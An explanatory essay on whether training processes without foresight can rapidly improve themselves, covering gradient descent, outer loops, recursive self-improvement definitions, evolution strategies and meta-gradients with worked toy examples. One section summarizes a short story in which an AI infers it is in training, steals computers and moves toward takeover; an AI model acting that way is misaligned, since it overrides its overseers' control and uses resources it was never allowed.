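# Can a training process without foresight improve itself quickly?

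## What is improving what when a model is trained?

Ajeya Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* introduces machine learning to outsiders as a way of getting a computer program by searching for it instead of writing it. Writing a program by hand requires knowing how to do the task, whereas machine learning requires a template with blanks in it, a large set of examples, and a way to score how well any filled-in version does on them. An optimization algorithm then searches for a good way to fill the blanks. In a modern language model (a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece), the template is a neural network and the blanks are its weights, which can number in the hundreds of billions. The algorithm is gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights a little at a time.

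People have wondered for decades whether machines could take over this work and speed it up. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's machine would know that it was designing machines, but gradient descent involves no such knowledge. Much of the tuning around it consists of trying a change and keeping it if the score goes up. One argument is that this sort of training cannot speed itself up sharply, and that a sharp speed-up requires a system that can plan and knows what it is improving. Whether the argument holds depends a good deal on which part of training it is about.

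### One step in numbers

The simplest model in Cotra's account is a straight line, a × x + b, where x is the input and a and b are the weights. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0, and the only training example has an input of 2 and a correct answer of 7. The model outputs 2, which is 5 too low. The loss measures how wrong the model is, and squaring the error gives a loss of 25.

To reduce the loss, gradient descent computes a derivative for each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly while the other stayed the same. For a the derivative is 2 × (−5) × 2 = −20, and for b it is 2 × (−5) = −10. These two numbers make up the gradient. Both are negative, so raising either weight slightly lowers the loss, and raising a lowers it twice as fast. A gradient step subtracts from each weight its derivative times a setting called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05,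 a goes from 1 to 2 and b goes from 0 to 0.5. The model now outputs 4.5, and the loss is 6.25.

Training a large model means repeating this step in a weight-update loop, with billions of weights and a fresh batch of examples each time.

### The answers, the loop and the outer loop

The step above improved the model's answers but not the training loop. At a learning rate of 0.05, every step halves the error, however long training runs. At 0.1, the model would have reached the target of 7 in one step. At 0.25, it would have overshot to 14.5 and the loss would have risen to 56.25. Changing the rate from 0.05 to 0.1 leaves the model's current answers the same and makes the loop much better at improving them. No gradient step makes that change, because the update rule just multiplies by 0.05 and has no term for what another rate would have done or how quickly the model will learn from the next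 batch.

The training process is everything that determines how the weights change: the optimizer (the update rule), the learning rate, the network's architecture, the data, the reward, the schedule and the code. An outer loop is whatever changes the training process and evaluates each change by its results. Natural selection is the usual example from biology. In AI the outer loop is mostly people, who make few attempts at full scale. Quintin Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that developers tune the process on small models and then put their computing power into one big training run, rather than spreading it over millions of slightly different runs. The evaluator, which scores the results, can also be changed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, puts methods that improve the evaluator in their own category because it defines "better"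 for everything else.

An outer loop can itself get better. Suppose a researcher has tried learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25, and found that one step multiplies the error by 0.5 and −1.5 respectively. The researcher could pick a third value at random, but a better method is to draw a straight line through the two results and try 0.1, where the line crosses zero. The researcher has then become better at finding changes, although the model and its update rule have not changed yet.

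### Climbing, guessing and planning

Local search methods start from one candidate, look at small variations on it, and move to a better one. Hill climbing, the simplest version, makes a small change and keeps it only if the score does not fall. UC Irvine's course slides *Local Search* list gradient descent as the form of hill climbing used when the candidates vary continuously. Plain gradient descent differs slightly because it takes each step without checking the result, which is how a learning rate of 0.25 causes damage. A small enough step does lower the loss on the current batch, which is all the step is meant to do. Like other searches that always take the best neighbouring option, gradient descent can get stuck where every small change makes things worse but a distant one would make them better. The *Local Search* section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*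 gives the textbook remedies, which are to restart somewhere random or to mix in random steps.

Gradient descent is still very different from blind search, in which proposed changes do not depend on any prediction of their effects. MIT's *Iterative RandOpt* is a recent example of blind search. It adds random noise to the weights of an already trained model, scores the altered copies on a task, merges the best few into one model and repeats the process from there. Starting from a good model matters because, according to the textbook chapter *Random search*, the computation needed for random guessing climbs steeply with the number of dimensions. A gradient, by contrast, is a prediction. In the worked example, the predicted fall in loss was 0.05 × (20² + 10²) = 25, which would have brought the loss to zero. The actual fall was 18.75, because the slope flattened on the way. The prediction was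 useful despite this error, but it covered only one step.

Planning means choosing steps by predicting their later effects, including steps that help only in combination. The two-weight model can show the difference. Suppose the outer loop can make two changes, halving the input before it reaches the model and raising the learning rate to 0.25.

| Input | Learning rate | Loss after one step |
|---|---|---|
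| 2 (as given) | 0.05 | 6.25 |
| 1 (halved) | 0.05 | 23.04 |
| 2 (as given) | 0.25 | 56.25 |
| 1 (halved) | 0.25 | 0 |

A hill climber that tests one change at a time rejects both. A planner that can work out how they interact makes both and finishes in a step. (The toy is forgiving, since a learning rate of 0.1 would have done the job alone. A real training process need not offer such a bypass.)

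Strategic self-awareness is a separate property. A system has it if it knows, in a way it can use, that it is being trained, how that training works, and what a change to the training would do. The two-weight model lacks this knowledge, since its weights encode a line and nothing in them represents the 0.05. A large model might have it, even if the loop that trained it does not, because a loop without foresight can in principle produce a model with some. Despite its sceptical title, the essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* allows that training might favour a model that searches internally when the task offers few shortcuts, as with agents in randomized mazes.

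### Modifying, improving, and improving the improver

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts self-changing software by what the change achieves. Self-modification alters the code but need not make it better, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to evade detection. Self-improvement makes the software better at its task while the method of improvement stays fixed, as when a genetic algorithm tunes parameters against a known score. Recursive self-improvement makes the system better at producing the next improvement. On Yampolskiy's account, engineering a faster kind of memory would qualify as recursive, but buying more memory does not, because the system gets no better at improving itself.

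Even an improver applied to itself may soon stop improving. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs. Run on its own code, it might gain 20 percent in speed the first time, 3 percent the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. The figures are illustrative, but diminishing returns are a real concern.

Recent definitions of self-improvement differ in how much they require. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that an AI system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised system in later work and later improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also requires the retained change to alter how the next improvement comes about. Many current systems don't meet this requirement, because the rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes stay largely fixed while the agent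 evolves. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between updates that merely persist and updates to the procedure that generates or admits later ones. RandOpt doesn't meet the stricter definition, because each round produces a better model but leaves the procedure for the next round unchanged.

The definition of recursion can determine the answer in advance. Under the loosest definition, a mindless loop that edits an agent and keeps the edits is already recursive, so recursion doesn't require foresight. Yampolskiy describes truly recursive systems as, in theory, free of diminishing returns, which makes speed part of the definition. It is more sensible to define recursion by what the change does, as the stricter surveys do, and to measure speed separately.

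In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the "self" in self-improvement refers only to a loop in which AI helps the research that produces better AI, which helps the research further. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that the improver may be a system of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, with no single program rewriting its own code. Such a system is recursive only if the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next, so adding more AI to it is not enough.

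### The argument and what would refute it

With the terms fixed, the argument runs as follows.

1. The loop proposes changes without foresight.
2. Helpful changes grow rarer as the process gets better.
3. A change that improves the improver gets no special credit. The loop keeps it only if it raises the score that the loop already uses.
4. So any speed-up stays slow until something in the loop can plan and knows what it is.

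Premise 1 has to mean that the process makes no prediction beyond the next step, since the gradient already forecasts the effect of that step. In that form, the premise is true of the weight-update loop. Whether it is true of outer loops depends on who or what proposes the changes. Researchers already look ahead to some extent. If a language model proposed the changes instead, and its edits fixed the failures that prompted them much more often than they fixed other failures, premise 1 would be false of that loop.

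Yampolskiy supports premise 2, arguing that after the "low-hanging fruit" is gone, useful changes become rarer and matter less. It would count against the premise if, over a long period, the same number of trials kept producing equally large gains, or if each improvement opened up more possibilities than it used up. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion may not follow, because improvements that take more trials to find can still arrive as often as before if the resources needed for each trial fall quickly enough.

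The distinction between loops matters most for premise 3. An outer loop that scores a learning rate by the loss at the end of a whole training run rewards faster learning, because faster learning lowers that loss. So the premise holds for the weight-update loop but fails for an outer loop that evaluates it. A narrower version still holds, since an ordinary outer loop gives no credit to changes in itself. Even that version would fail for a method that scored a change by what its descendants went on to achieve, if the method worked. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes an attempt at this, the Huxley Gödel Machine, which estimates the long-term fitness of whole lineages of self-modifying agents.

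The same paper contains the closest thing to a defence of step 4. Zhang and colleagues propose that a system crosses the threshold to fully autonomous recursive self-improvement when it can form, access and use a sufficiently complete description of whatever it is improving. They call introspection a "candidate necessary condition", and they find no convincing case of a deployed system that improves its own capacity to improve. Their evidence is that current self-improvement loops tend to level off within a few rounds and rely on outside benchmarks. A missing self-model could explain this, but so could poor feedback or training data spoiled by the models' own output. The paper treats spoiled data as a separate cause.

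Step 4 also goes beyond what the premises support. They explain why a short-sighted loop would be slow, but they don't show that speeding it up requires planning or self-knowledge, let alone both. A planner that didn't know it was in training could still improve its own training code if it was told the code belonged to someone else. One sharp, sustained speed-up in a loop that lacked planning or self-knowledge would refute step 4. A system that had both and stayed slow would not refute it, because step 4 is only a claim that both are necessary.

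### A fictional case

The writer Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* depicts this sequence. A researcher starts a routine experiment, HQU. HQU is a product of evolutionary search, which Branwen calls "about as stupid as an optimization process can be and still work". An outer loop runs programs in simulated games and gives more computing power to those that earn more reward. The search reinvents neural networks and gradient descent, and then finds a rule that lets HQU learn while running.

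About an hour in, HQU makes a slightly better choice than usual and the gains start to compound. Branwen offers several possible causes, none of which involves planning, including a line of code that normalizes some values, a repaired memory error and dumb luck. HQU arrives at the concept of being an agent in a world ("HQU now has an I") only after a day, and then infers that it is in training and that its reward is a piece of software. The steepest gains come later. Some come from stolen computers, which don't count as recursive improvement on Yampolskiy's test. Others do count, such as a new optimization method that cuts decades of training to days. So Branwen's order of events only half matches the argument, since the gains start to compound before HQU has a concept of itself but are steepest afterward.

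A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* could not work out which loop was doing the optimizing. The reader asked how many loops are nested, whether the outermost one is evolutionary search or gradient descent, whether the world model vanishes at the end of each run, and whether anything after the first day would go differently if HQU were simply an enormous conventional model. The story answers the third question, since HQU copies its final weights into the next episode. The other questions are fair, and they bear directly on premise 3. If the lucky choice was a change to one model's weights, nothing in the weight-update loop rewarded it for speeding up later learning. But if it was a change to the evolved learning rule, the outer loop would have favored it, because a better rule earns more reward by the end of the run. Branwen's list of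 causes is consistent with either possibility.

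## How fast can search without foresight improve anything?

A search's improvement rate is the number of trials it runs per day, times the chance that a trial helps, times the average gain when one does. Foresight raises the chance and the gain, because someone who can predict results wastes fewer trials and can risk bigger changes. Extra computers raise the number of trials and require no understanding. So a search without foresight can improve faster than one with it, if it has enough computers to make up for its lower success rate and smaller gains.

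Suppose a training process has 100 on-off settings, half of them wrong at the start, and each correct setting adds one point to the score regardless of the others. An outer loop flips one setting at random, trains a small model for an hour, and keeps the flip unless the score falls. The loop tries 24 flips a day, and half of them help at first, so it starts by gaining 24 × 0.5 = 12 points a day. When only one wrong setting remains, one flip in 100 helps, and the gain falls to 0.24 points a day.

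Premise 2 of the argument holds here, since helpful changes become 50 times rarer as the loop runs. But the loop still finishes in about 450 trials, or 19 days. Guessing all 100 settings from scratch on every trial would take about 10³⁰ trials.

### Guessing from a fixed pool

Fresh guessing is the worst case for a blind search, because no trial builds on an earlier one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best result improves with the number of trials like this:

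| Independent trials | Typical best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

Records also become rarer as trials continue, whatever the shape of the curve. The best of n independent trials is equally likely to be any of them, so the nth trial sets a record with probability 1/n. Adding up 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on gives, on average, about 7.5 records in the first 1,000 trials and about 14 in the first million. At one trial an hour, the first 1,000 trials take six weeks, and getting about seven more records takes more than a century.

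In this example, the pool of candidates is as good at the end as at the start, and progress slows only because the best result so far gets harder to beat. A flattening curve is therefore weak evidence that good changes have run out. Each doubling of the total number of trials produces about 0.7 of a new record on average, so steady progress needs exponentially growing effort. Faster training might supply some of that growth, a feedback discussed in a later section. Hill climbing avoids this slowdown to the extent that each trial starts from the best result so far, which improves the whole pool.

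### What a gradient saves

In a model with d weights, each of which can move by any amount, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/√d. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The typical value is about 0.71 for the two-weight model in the previous section and about 1/84,000 for a large model with 7 billion weights.

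A small random step helps about half the time, since a random direction is as likely to point downhill as uphill, but the gain is usually small. On a bowl that curves equally in every direction, the best step along a line whose angle to the gradient has cosine c lowers the loss c² times as much as the best step along the gradient. With d weights, c² averages exactly 1/d over random directions, so matching one gradient step takes about d random directions. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing a gradient, takes only a few times as much compute as running the model, however many weights there are, so with 7 billion weights it replaces billions of guesses.

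Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny proved a more general result, which Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of Nesterov's work. The theorem assumes that the function of d variables is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most L. The search starts within a distance R of a minimum and measures the function exactly. At each step it compares the value at its current point with the value at a randomly shifted point, then moves along the shift in proportion to the difference. It needs on the order of d × LR²/ε measurements to get within ε of the minimum value on average, whereas ordinary gradient descent needs on the order of LR²/ε gradients.

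Faster versions of both methods replace LR²/ε with its square root but keep the factor of d. Gasnikov and colleagues also report a matching lower bound, which means that over a range of moderate accuracies, no method that uses only function values can avoid the factor of d on this class of problems.

The factor depends on the assumptions, and it falls to √d if the minimum lies in an ℓ₁ ball, a region where only a few coordinates can be large. The theorem also assumes that the loss is convex, which isn't true of neural networks, so it is only a guide to how slow blind search should be when training them.

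The factor of d is a much smaller problem for outer loops. A loop that tunes 20 settings of a training process has d = 20, and it can afford 20 times as many trials if trials are cheap. They usually aren't, because each one is a training run. (Some of these settings have gradients of their own, called meta-gradients, which the next section covers.)

### Changes that help only together

How long a stuck hill climber takes to escape depends on what separates it from something better.

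Suppose two changes to a training process each do harm alone but help together, like the halved input and the higher learning rate in the two-weight model. Each trial tests a random bundle of changes, and each of these two appears in one bundle in 1,000. A loop that rejects every bundle that does harm must wait for one that contains both, which happens about once in a million trials. The table compares this with other ways of searching.

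| How the search proceeds | Expected trials | Time at one trial an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects anything harmful | 1,000,000 | 114 years |
| Gives every harmful variant 100 follow-up trials | 530,000 | 61 years |
| Gives only the mildest tenth 100 follow-up trials | 58,000 | 6.6 years |
| Keeps neutral changes, and each change is harmless alone | 2,000 | 83 days |
| Tests every pair from a shortlist of 50 | at most 1,225 | at most 51 days |

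The second and third rows describe populations, which keep several variants, including some that are worse than the best. A population that keeps everything saves only about half the trials, because it uses nearly all its effort on variants that never lead to an improvement. It does much better if it can discard the worst variants, but the figure in the third row assumes that the two useful changes are always in the mildest tenth.

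Neutral changes make a far larger difference. If neither change does harm alone, one of the two occurs after about 500 trials and is kept. Getting both takes 2,000 trials in total because the calculation assumes that a later trial is as likely to undo the first change as to add the second.

The last row assumes a modest plan, in which someone predicts which 50 changes might interact without knowing which pair will work. A blind loop would need a billion trials, or 114,000 years, to find three changes that help only together. The shortlist of 50 contains 19,600 triples, which would take a little over two years to test. A thousand machines working in parallel would cut the blind search for a pair from 114 years to six weeks, but a blind search for a triple would still take them 114 years.

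This arithmetic supports what step 4 of the argument says about planning, but it doesn't support the claim about self-knowledge, since an outsider could have written the shortlist. Planning also has only a small advantage over a search with harmless intermediate steps (1,225 trials against 2,000). How much planning helps therefore depends heavily on how often valuable changes to training require first going through steps that do serious harm, which can't be determined by arithmetic.

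### Thirty guesses in seven billion dimensions

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) improved language models by adding random noise to all their weights. That should be impossible if the factor of d applied to language models. The paper used 30 noisy copies at a time, while earlier work with the same family of methods had used 10,000 or more, on networks with a few million weights at most.

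An evolution strategy of this kind improves a model without computing a gradient. In each round, it makes 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise to each, and scores them all on a task. It then moves the original by a weighted average of the 30 noise vectors, with positive weights for copies that scored above the group's mean and negative weights for those that scored below it.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. Qiu and colleagues compared their method with PPO and GRPO, two standard forms of reinforcement learning, and gave every method the same number of scored answers. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the seven models, with GRPO at the better of two settings. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

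| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Across all seven models, the evolution strategy gained an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. In most cases it matched the reinforcement-learning result with less than a fifth as many scored answers. The team used the same settings for every evolution-strategy run but tuned them separately for each reinforcement-learning run.

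This result is strong evidence that blind perturbation can work at this scale, but it doesn't show that blind perturbation beats exact gradients. The correctness of a puzzle answer has no usable derivative, so PPO and GRPO have to make noisy estimates of a gradient from sampled answers. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of sampling, on one puzzle where reinforcement learning was already known to do poorly with some models.

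*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that the plain method is unsound. With so few copies, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the best one, and repeated moves along unrelated directions can carry the model far from where it started. The paper proposes searching a much smaller space built from directions already known to help.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) accept the geometry in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* and explain why the method works anyway. In their analysis, an update to a 7-billion-weight model moves it 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in a useful one. The ratio is √(d/N), where d is the number of weights and N is the number of copies. The model can evidently move that far in irrelevant directions without getting much worse.

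On Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, some noisy copies beat the model they were made from early in training. Partway through, the share of copies that did so fell to about zero, yet the model kept improving.

In billions of dimensions, random noise vectors all have almost the same length, so they do roughly the same amount of general damage. Subtracting the group's mean score removes this shared damage, and the remaining differences show which copies had noise that pointed in a good direction. To check this, Dailey and colleagues applied 300 noise vectors at several strengths. They found that vectors that scored relatively well at damaging strengths also tended to do so at gentle ones.

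With weaker noise, some copies did beat the original, but training was slower because the small differences in score were hard to distinguish from random variation. Moving toward only the best of the 30 copies, with the step scaled down to normal size, worked less well than averaging all of them.

This complicates the improvement-rate product. If each noisy copy counts as a trial, the chance that a trial helps is zero, and so is the predicted rate. The whole round of 30 copies therefore has to count as one trial. Each copy is still a blind proposal, but together they produce an estimate of the slope, which the next step uses as a prediction. Blind sampling can thus provide the same one step of foresight as a gradient.

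The number of copies needed also depends on how they are scored. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement over population size to this. Training can work with a population of one when the score reflects how much probability the model gave to the right answer, but right-or-wrong scoring often requires about 30. When two copies get the same number of answers right, their scores don't show which is better, so a search that looks very inefficient may just have a coarse score. Cho and Han's formula for how often these ties occur was off by 0.02 on average across 12 set-ups.

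### Why most of the dimensions may not matter

The model in Dailey and colleagues' paper shows where the factor of d could go. If measurement noise is negligible and the perturbations are small, the expected gain from one round is roughly

α‖g‖ − α²T/(2N)

where α is the step size, ‖g‖ is the steepness of the slope, N is the number of copies and T is the curvature added up over all directions. The number of weights doesn't appear. A direction in which the score is flat adds nothing to T, so movement along it costs nothing.

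Suppose that r directions each have curvature q and all the others are flat, so that T = rq. The best step size is then N‖g‖/(rq), which gives a gain of N‖g‖²/(2rq). An ideal gradient step would gain ‖g‖²/(2q). Each round therefore gains N/r as much as a gradient step, as long as N is well below r, and matching one full gradient step takes about r scored copies. That would be about 33 rounds of 30 copies if r were 1,000, and about 233 million rounds if all 7 billion directions curved equally.

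So the speed of blind search depends on the number of directions that matter, called the effective dimension r, rather than on the total number of directions. It is less certain that r is small for language models. Qiu and colleagues offer low dimension only as a possible reason for their result, and Gasnikov and colleagues call it a research hypothesis when they discuss MeZO, another method that fine-tunes language models without backpropagation.

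Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*. They froze 18 language models and trained only one constant vector per layer, which the model adds to its internal state for every input. Average accuracy over 17 tasks rose from 62.0 to 74.6 percent. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small add-on matrices, reached 74.5 percent. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the constant vectors contained about 40,000 numbers in total, and fewer might be enough. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the frozen model already has the ability but needs help using it.

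Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested the neighbourhood of trained models more directly by adding random noise to Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and counting how often it improved accuracy by a given margin. That frequency is the second factor in the improvement-rate product, and it rose steadily with model size. They then made use of these frequent improvements in the original form of RandOpt, which tries thousands of random perturbations once, keeps the best 50 resulting models and combines their answers by vote. With 2,000 perturbations on 200 processors, RandOpt brought a 7-billion-weight model to 70 percent on Countdown in 3.2 minutes.

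Voting accounts for part of that success. PPO and GRPO models normally answer once, and when Gan and Isola applied voting to their answers too, they reached about 79 percent on the same task. Some of the improvement was also superficial. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 19.0 points of RandOpt's gain came from putting answers in the required format, and 12.3 points came from solving problems that the original model had got wrong.

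Gan and Isola found that helpful changes became more common as the starting model got larger and better, which is the opposite of what premise 2 says. But Dailey and colleagues found that the share of helpful changes fell to zero within one training run. The premise seems to describe progress on one task from one starting point better than it describes the move to a stronger starting point.

RandOpt's accuracy stayed near zero on models without pretraining, and the method did not improve GPT-2, a language model with about 0.1 billion weights. In a small experiment, Gan and Isola trained networks to continue simple curves. Adding noise to the weights of an untrained network barely changed its predictions. Adding noise to a network trained on many kinds of curve produced a wide range of continuations, some of them close to the test curve. A network trained only on straight lines already did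 so well on a straight-line test that noise could not improve it.

Evolution strategies depend less on pretraining than one-shot guessing does. Dailey and colleagues trained a network with 60,000 weights to recognize handwritten digits, starting from random weights and using 16 copies per round. But at the scale of language models, all of the successes described above started from weights that gradient descent had already trained using a great deal of computation.

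These results do refute a simple version of the argument, that a search without foresight must be slow whatever it works on. Blind proposals raised one model's score on Countdown from 0.1 to 14.4 percent. As with RandOpt, however, only the model improves and the search procedure stays the same. RandOpt's returns also appear to level off with more guesses and larger models, and Gan and Isola suggest that more improvement may require searching farther from the trained weights, where good changes could again be rare.

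### When an outer loop isn't worth building

Evolutionary outer loops can take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the gradient training inside them, according to *Knowing in Advance When an Evolutionary Outer Loop Will Not Help* (Kumaresan, 2026). Kumaresan proposes a test to run before building one. The test tries several methods that need little compute, including random choices and choices based on a single gradient calculation, on the measure that the final project will use. The rule is to skip the outer loop if R = s/G is at least 90 percent, where s is the gain from the best single-calculation method and G is the best gain from any of the methods tried. Kumaresan pre-registered the rule, fixing it before seeing the results.

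In one application, the task was to choose which small fraction of a model's weights to train. Training only weights picked by the size of their gradients scored between 0.324 and 0.344, depending on the fraction, while training all the weights scored 0.302. R was about 1, so Kumaresan didn't build the evolutionary search. The test took 50 to 70 hours of processor time, and he estimates that the first stage of the search would have taken more than 400. At those rates, the test saves as much time as it uses if it correctly stops about one project in six.

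Two searches that did run gave poor results. In one, a loop evolved and inherited its choices of weights, and the model kept 0.805 of its performance after heavy noise, compared with 0.906 for fresh random choices, though this rests on only two runs. The other search evolved a model made of several specialist networks. Its one significant gain came from a fixed change to the component that chooses between specialists, and the evolution had no detectable effect.

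The rule has a logical gap because G covers only the low-compute methods. R therefore equals 1 whenever a single-calculation method is the best of them, however well the outer loop might have done. Kumaresan says that a task with R below 90 percent where the outer loop still failed would refute the rule. It would be a more serious mistake to skip the loop on a task with R above 90 percent where it would have won, and people who follow the rule won't discover that mistake because they never build the loop.

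A later test partly fills the gap. The task was to choose worked examples for a language model's prompt. A step-by-step method with a small budget reached 76.2 percent accuracy, and random search with the outer loop's full budget reached 78.5 percent. The step-by-step method therefore achieved 97 percent of random search's accuracy, though this ratio of raw accuracies makes it look better than a comparison of gains would.

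All of these cases come from one laboratory, with one to three runs each. Kumaresan suggests that an outer loop is worth running only when it improves something that gradients and single calculations can't reach, but he has no example from a real task. In his one positive case, a synthetic problem with R around 0.004, an evolution strategy closed 55.9 percent of the gap to perfect performance, while gradient descent closed 0.2 percent. However, the experimenters had matched each component to its correct use in advance, and without that help the evolution strategy did no better than chance.

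## Can gradient descent improve its own training process?

The loss at the end of a training run depends on settings such as the learning rate. Where that dependence is smooth, the loss has a derivative with respect to the setting, just as it does with respect to the weights. This derivative, called the meta-gradient, gives the direction to move the setting and roughly how much the final loss will respond. An outer loop can use it to predict the effect of its next step instead of trying settings blindly.

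### Differentiating through two steps

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and the loss is w², whose derivative is 2w. Training starts at w = 1 and takes two steps at a learning rate of α = 0.1. Each step subtracts α × 2w from w, which multiplies w by 1 − 2α = 0.8. So w goes from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64, and the final loss is 0.64² ≈ 0.41.

The learning rate α affects the final weight through both steps. Scaling the last step changes the final weight by −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 per unit of α. Scaling the earlier step changes the middle weight by −2 per unit of α, and the last step multiplies that change by 0.8, which adds another −1.6. The final weight therefore changes by −3.2 per unit of α. The final loss changes by 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 per unit of the final weight, so the meta-gradient is 1.28 × (−3.2), or about −4.1.

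The meta-gradient is negative, so a higher rate would have ended in a lower loss. Subtracting 0.05 times the meta-gradient raises the rate to about 0.305, and a fresh run at that rate ends with a loss of 0.023.

Researchers call this method unrolling, because it writes out the whole run as one long calculation and differentiates through it. Unrolling can also train a learned optimizer, a neural network that computes weight updates in place of a hand-written rule. The optimizer's weights are settings of the training process, and one meta-gradient includes a derivative for each of them. Training the optimizer takes two nested loops. In the inner loop, the optimizer trains a model for a number of steps. Each step of the outer loop then adjusts the optimizer based on how well the model trained.

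### What breaks over thousands of steps

The factor of 0.8 in the example is the share of a change in the weight that remains after the next step. In a model with many weights, the factor becomes a matrix called the Jacobian. The learning rate's effect on the first step passes through every later step, so the meta-gradient of a long run contains long products of Jacobians. Over 10,000 steps, a factor of 0.99 per step shrinks an early effect to about 10⁻⁴⁴ of its size, and a factor of 1.01 multiplies it by about 10⁴³. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, trace failures in robot simulation, materials physics and learned optimizers to these products.

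The derivative can explode even while the loss stays small. For example, the loss (w² − 1)²/4 has minima at 1 and −1, and with a learning rate of 2, each update changes the weight w to 3w − 2w³. A run that starts between −1.41 and 1.41 stays in that range, and its loss never exceeds 0.25. But a tiny change in the starting weight typically triples at every step, so after 100 steps the derivative of the final weight with respect to the starting weight is around 10⁴⁷. Two runs that start a billionth apart are unrelated after about 20 steps. The derivative is correct, but the slope it describes holds over too small a distance for an outer loop to use.

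A learning rate below 1 would stabilize this toy example. Metz and colleagues say that very small learning rates can also restore stability in real training, but that optimization generally moves toward the unstable regions. In one of their experiments, a learned optimizer trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, with no randomness. Over short runs, the loss was a smooth function of the optimizer's weights. Over longer runs it became jagged in places, and at some settings the variance of the meta-gradient grew exponentially with the length of the run. The team chose the direction it plotted from ten candidates to highlight the problem, and many randomly chosen directions were flat and well behaved, so the meta-gradient explodes at some settings but not all.

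Memory is also a problem, because plain backpropagation through N steps has to store every intermediate state. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, one copy of the weights takes 14 gigabytes, so 10,000 steps would take 140 terabytes. Storing only some states and recomputing the rest reduces the number of copies to about √N. Here that is about 100 copies, which would still take about 1.4 terabytes.

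The usual remedy for both problems is truncation, or differentiating through only a short stretch of the run. Truncation saves memory and keeps the products short, but it can change which setting looks best. Suppose the loss is 5x² + 0.05y², which is steep in x and shallow in y, and training starts at x = 1 and y = 10.

| Learning rate | Loss after 1 step | Loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.101 | 4.90 | 0.66 |
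| 0.19 | 8.86 | 0.11 |

The rate of 0.101 is the best for a single step because it removes almost all the error in x. A meta-gradient computed over one step would converge to this rate, although the higher rate gives a loss six times lower by step 100.

The right length for a truncated stretch can be hard to find. Metz and colleagues tried to train a simulated four-legged robot by differentiating through 400 steps of its movement, and found no settings that worked. With short stretches, the robot learned to lunge forward a little and stay on its feet. It learned to walk only within a narrow range of intermediate lengths.

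Many design choices have no derivative. A network can have 12 layers or 13, but nothing in between, and a line of code is either replaced or not. Meta-gradients can therefore improve only the continuously adjustable numbers inside a training process that someone has already designed.

### Why researchers go back to trial and error

When the meta-gradient explodes, an evolution strategy can often estimate a more useful slope by comparing whole training runs at slightly different settings. It never multiplies Jacobians, so the size of its estimate is limited by how much the runs' scores differ. In the toy example with two minima, the loss stays between 0 and 0.25, so comparing two learning rates 0.1 apart gives a slope of at most 2.5.

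Metz and colleagues show the same effect with a curve that has small ripples on top of a broad valley. As the ripples get tighter, the exact derivative varies more and more from point to point, while an estimate from random trials keeps the same variance. The random trials average over the ripples, so the estimate reflects the slope of the valley. The drawback is the factor of d from the previous section, where d is the number of settings. This is often worth accepting, since the variance of the exact method can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

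Evolution strategies also made longer stretches practical in training learned optimizers. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) report starting with stretches of 240 to 360 steps using an evolution strategy, whereas earlier teams that used unrolled derivatives started with 20 or 50. So in this field, trial and error improved on the more directed method of using derivatives.

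### Learning rates that adjust themselves

The meta-gradient that takes the least compute covers only one step. Differentiating the current loss with respect to the learning rate used in the last step gives minus the dot product of the last two gradients. The learning rate should rise if these gradients point the same way, because the last step was too short, and fall if they point in opposite directions, because the step overshot.

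In the w² example, the first two gradients are 2 and 1.6, so this derivative, called a hypergradient, is −3.2. Subtracting 0.05 times the hypergradient from the learning rate raises it from 0.1 to 0.26 before the second step, which then ends at a loss of 0.15 instead of 0.41. The method needs to store only the previous gradient, so memory doesn't prevent its use.

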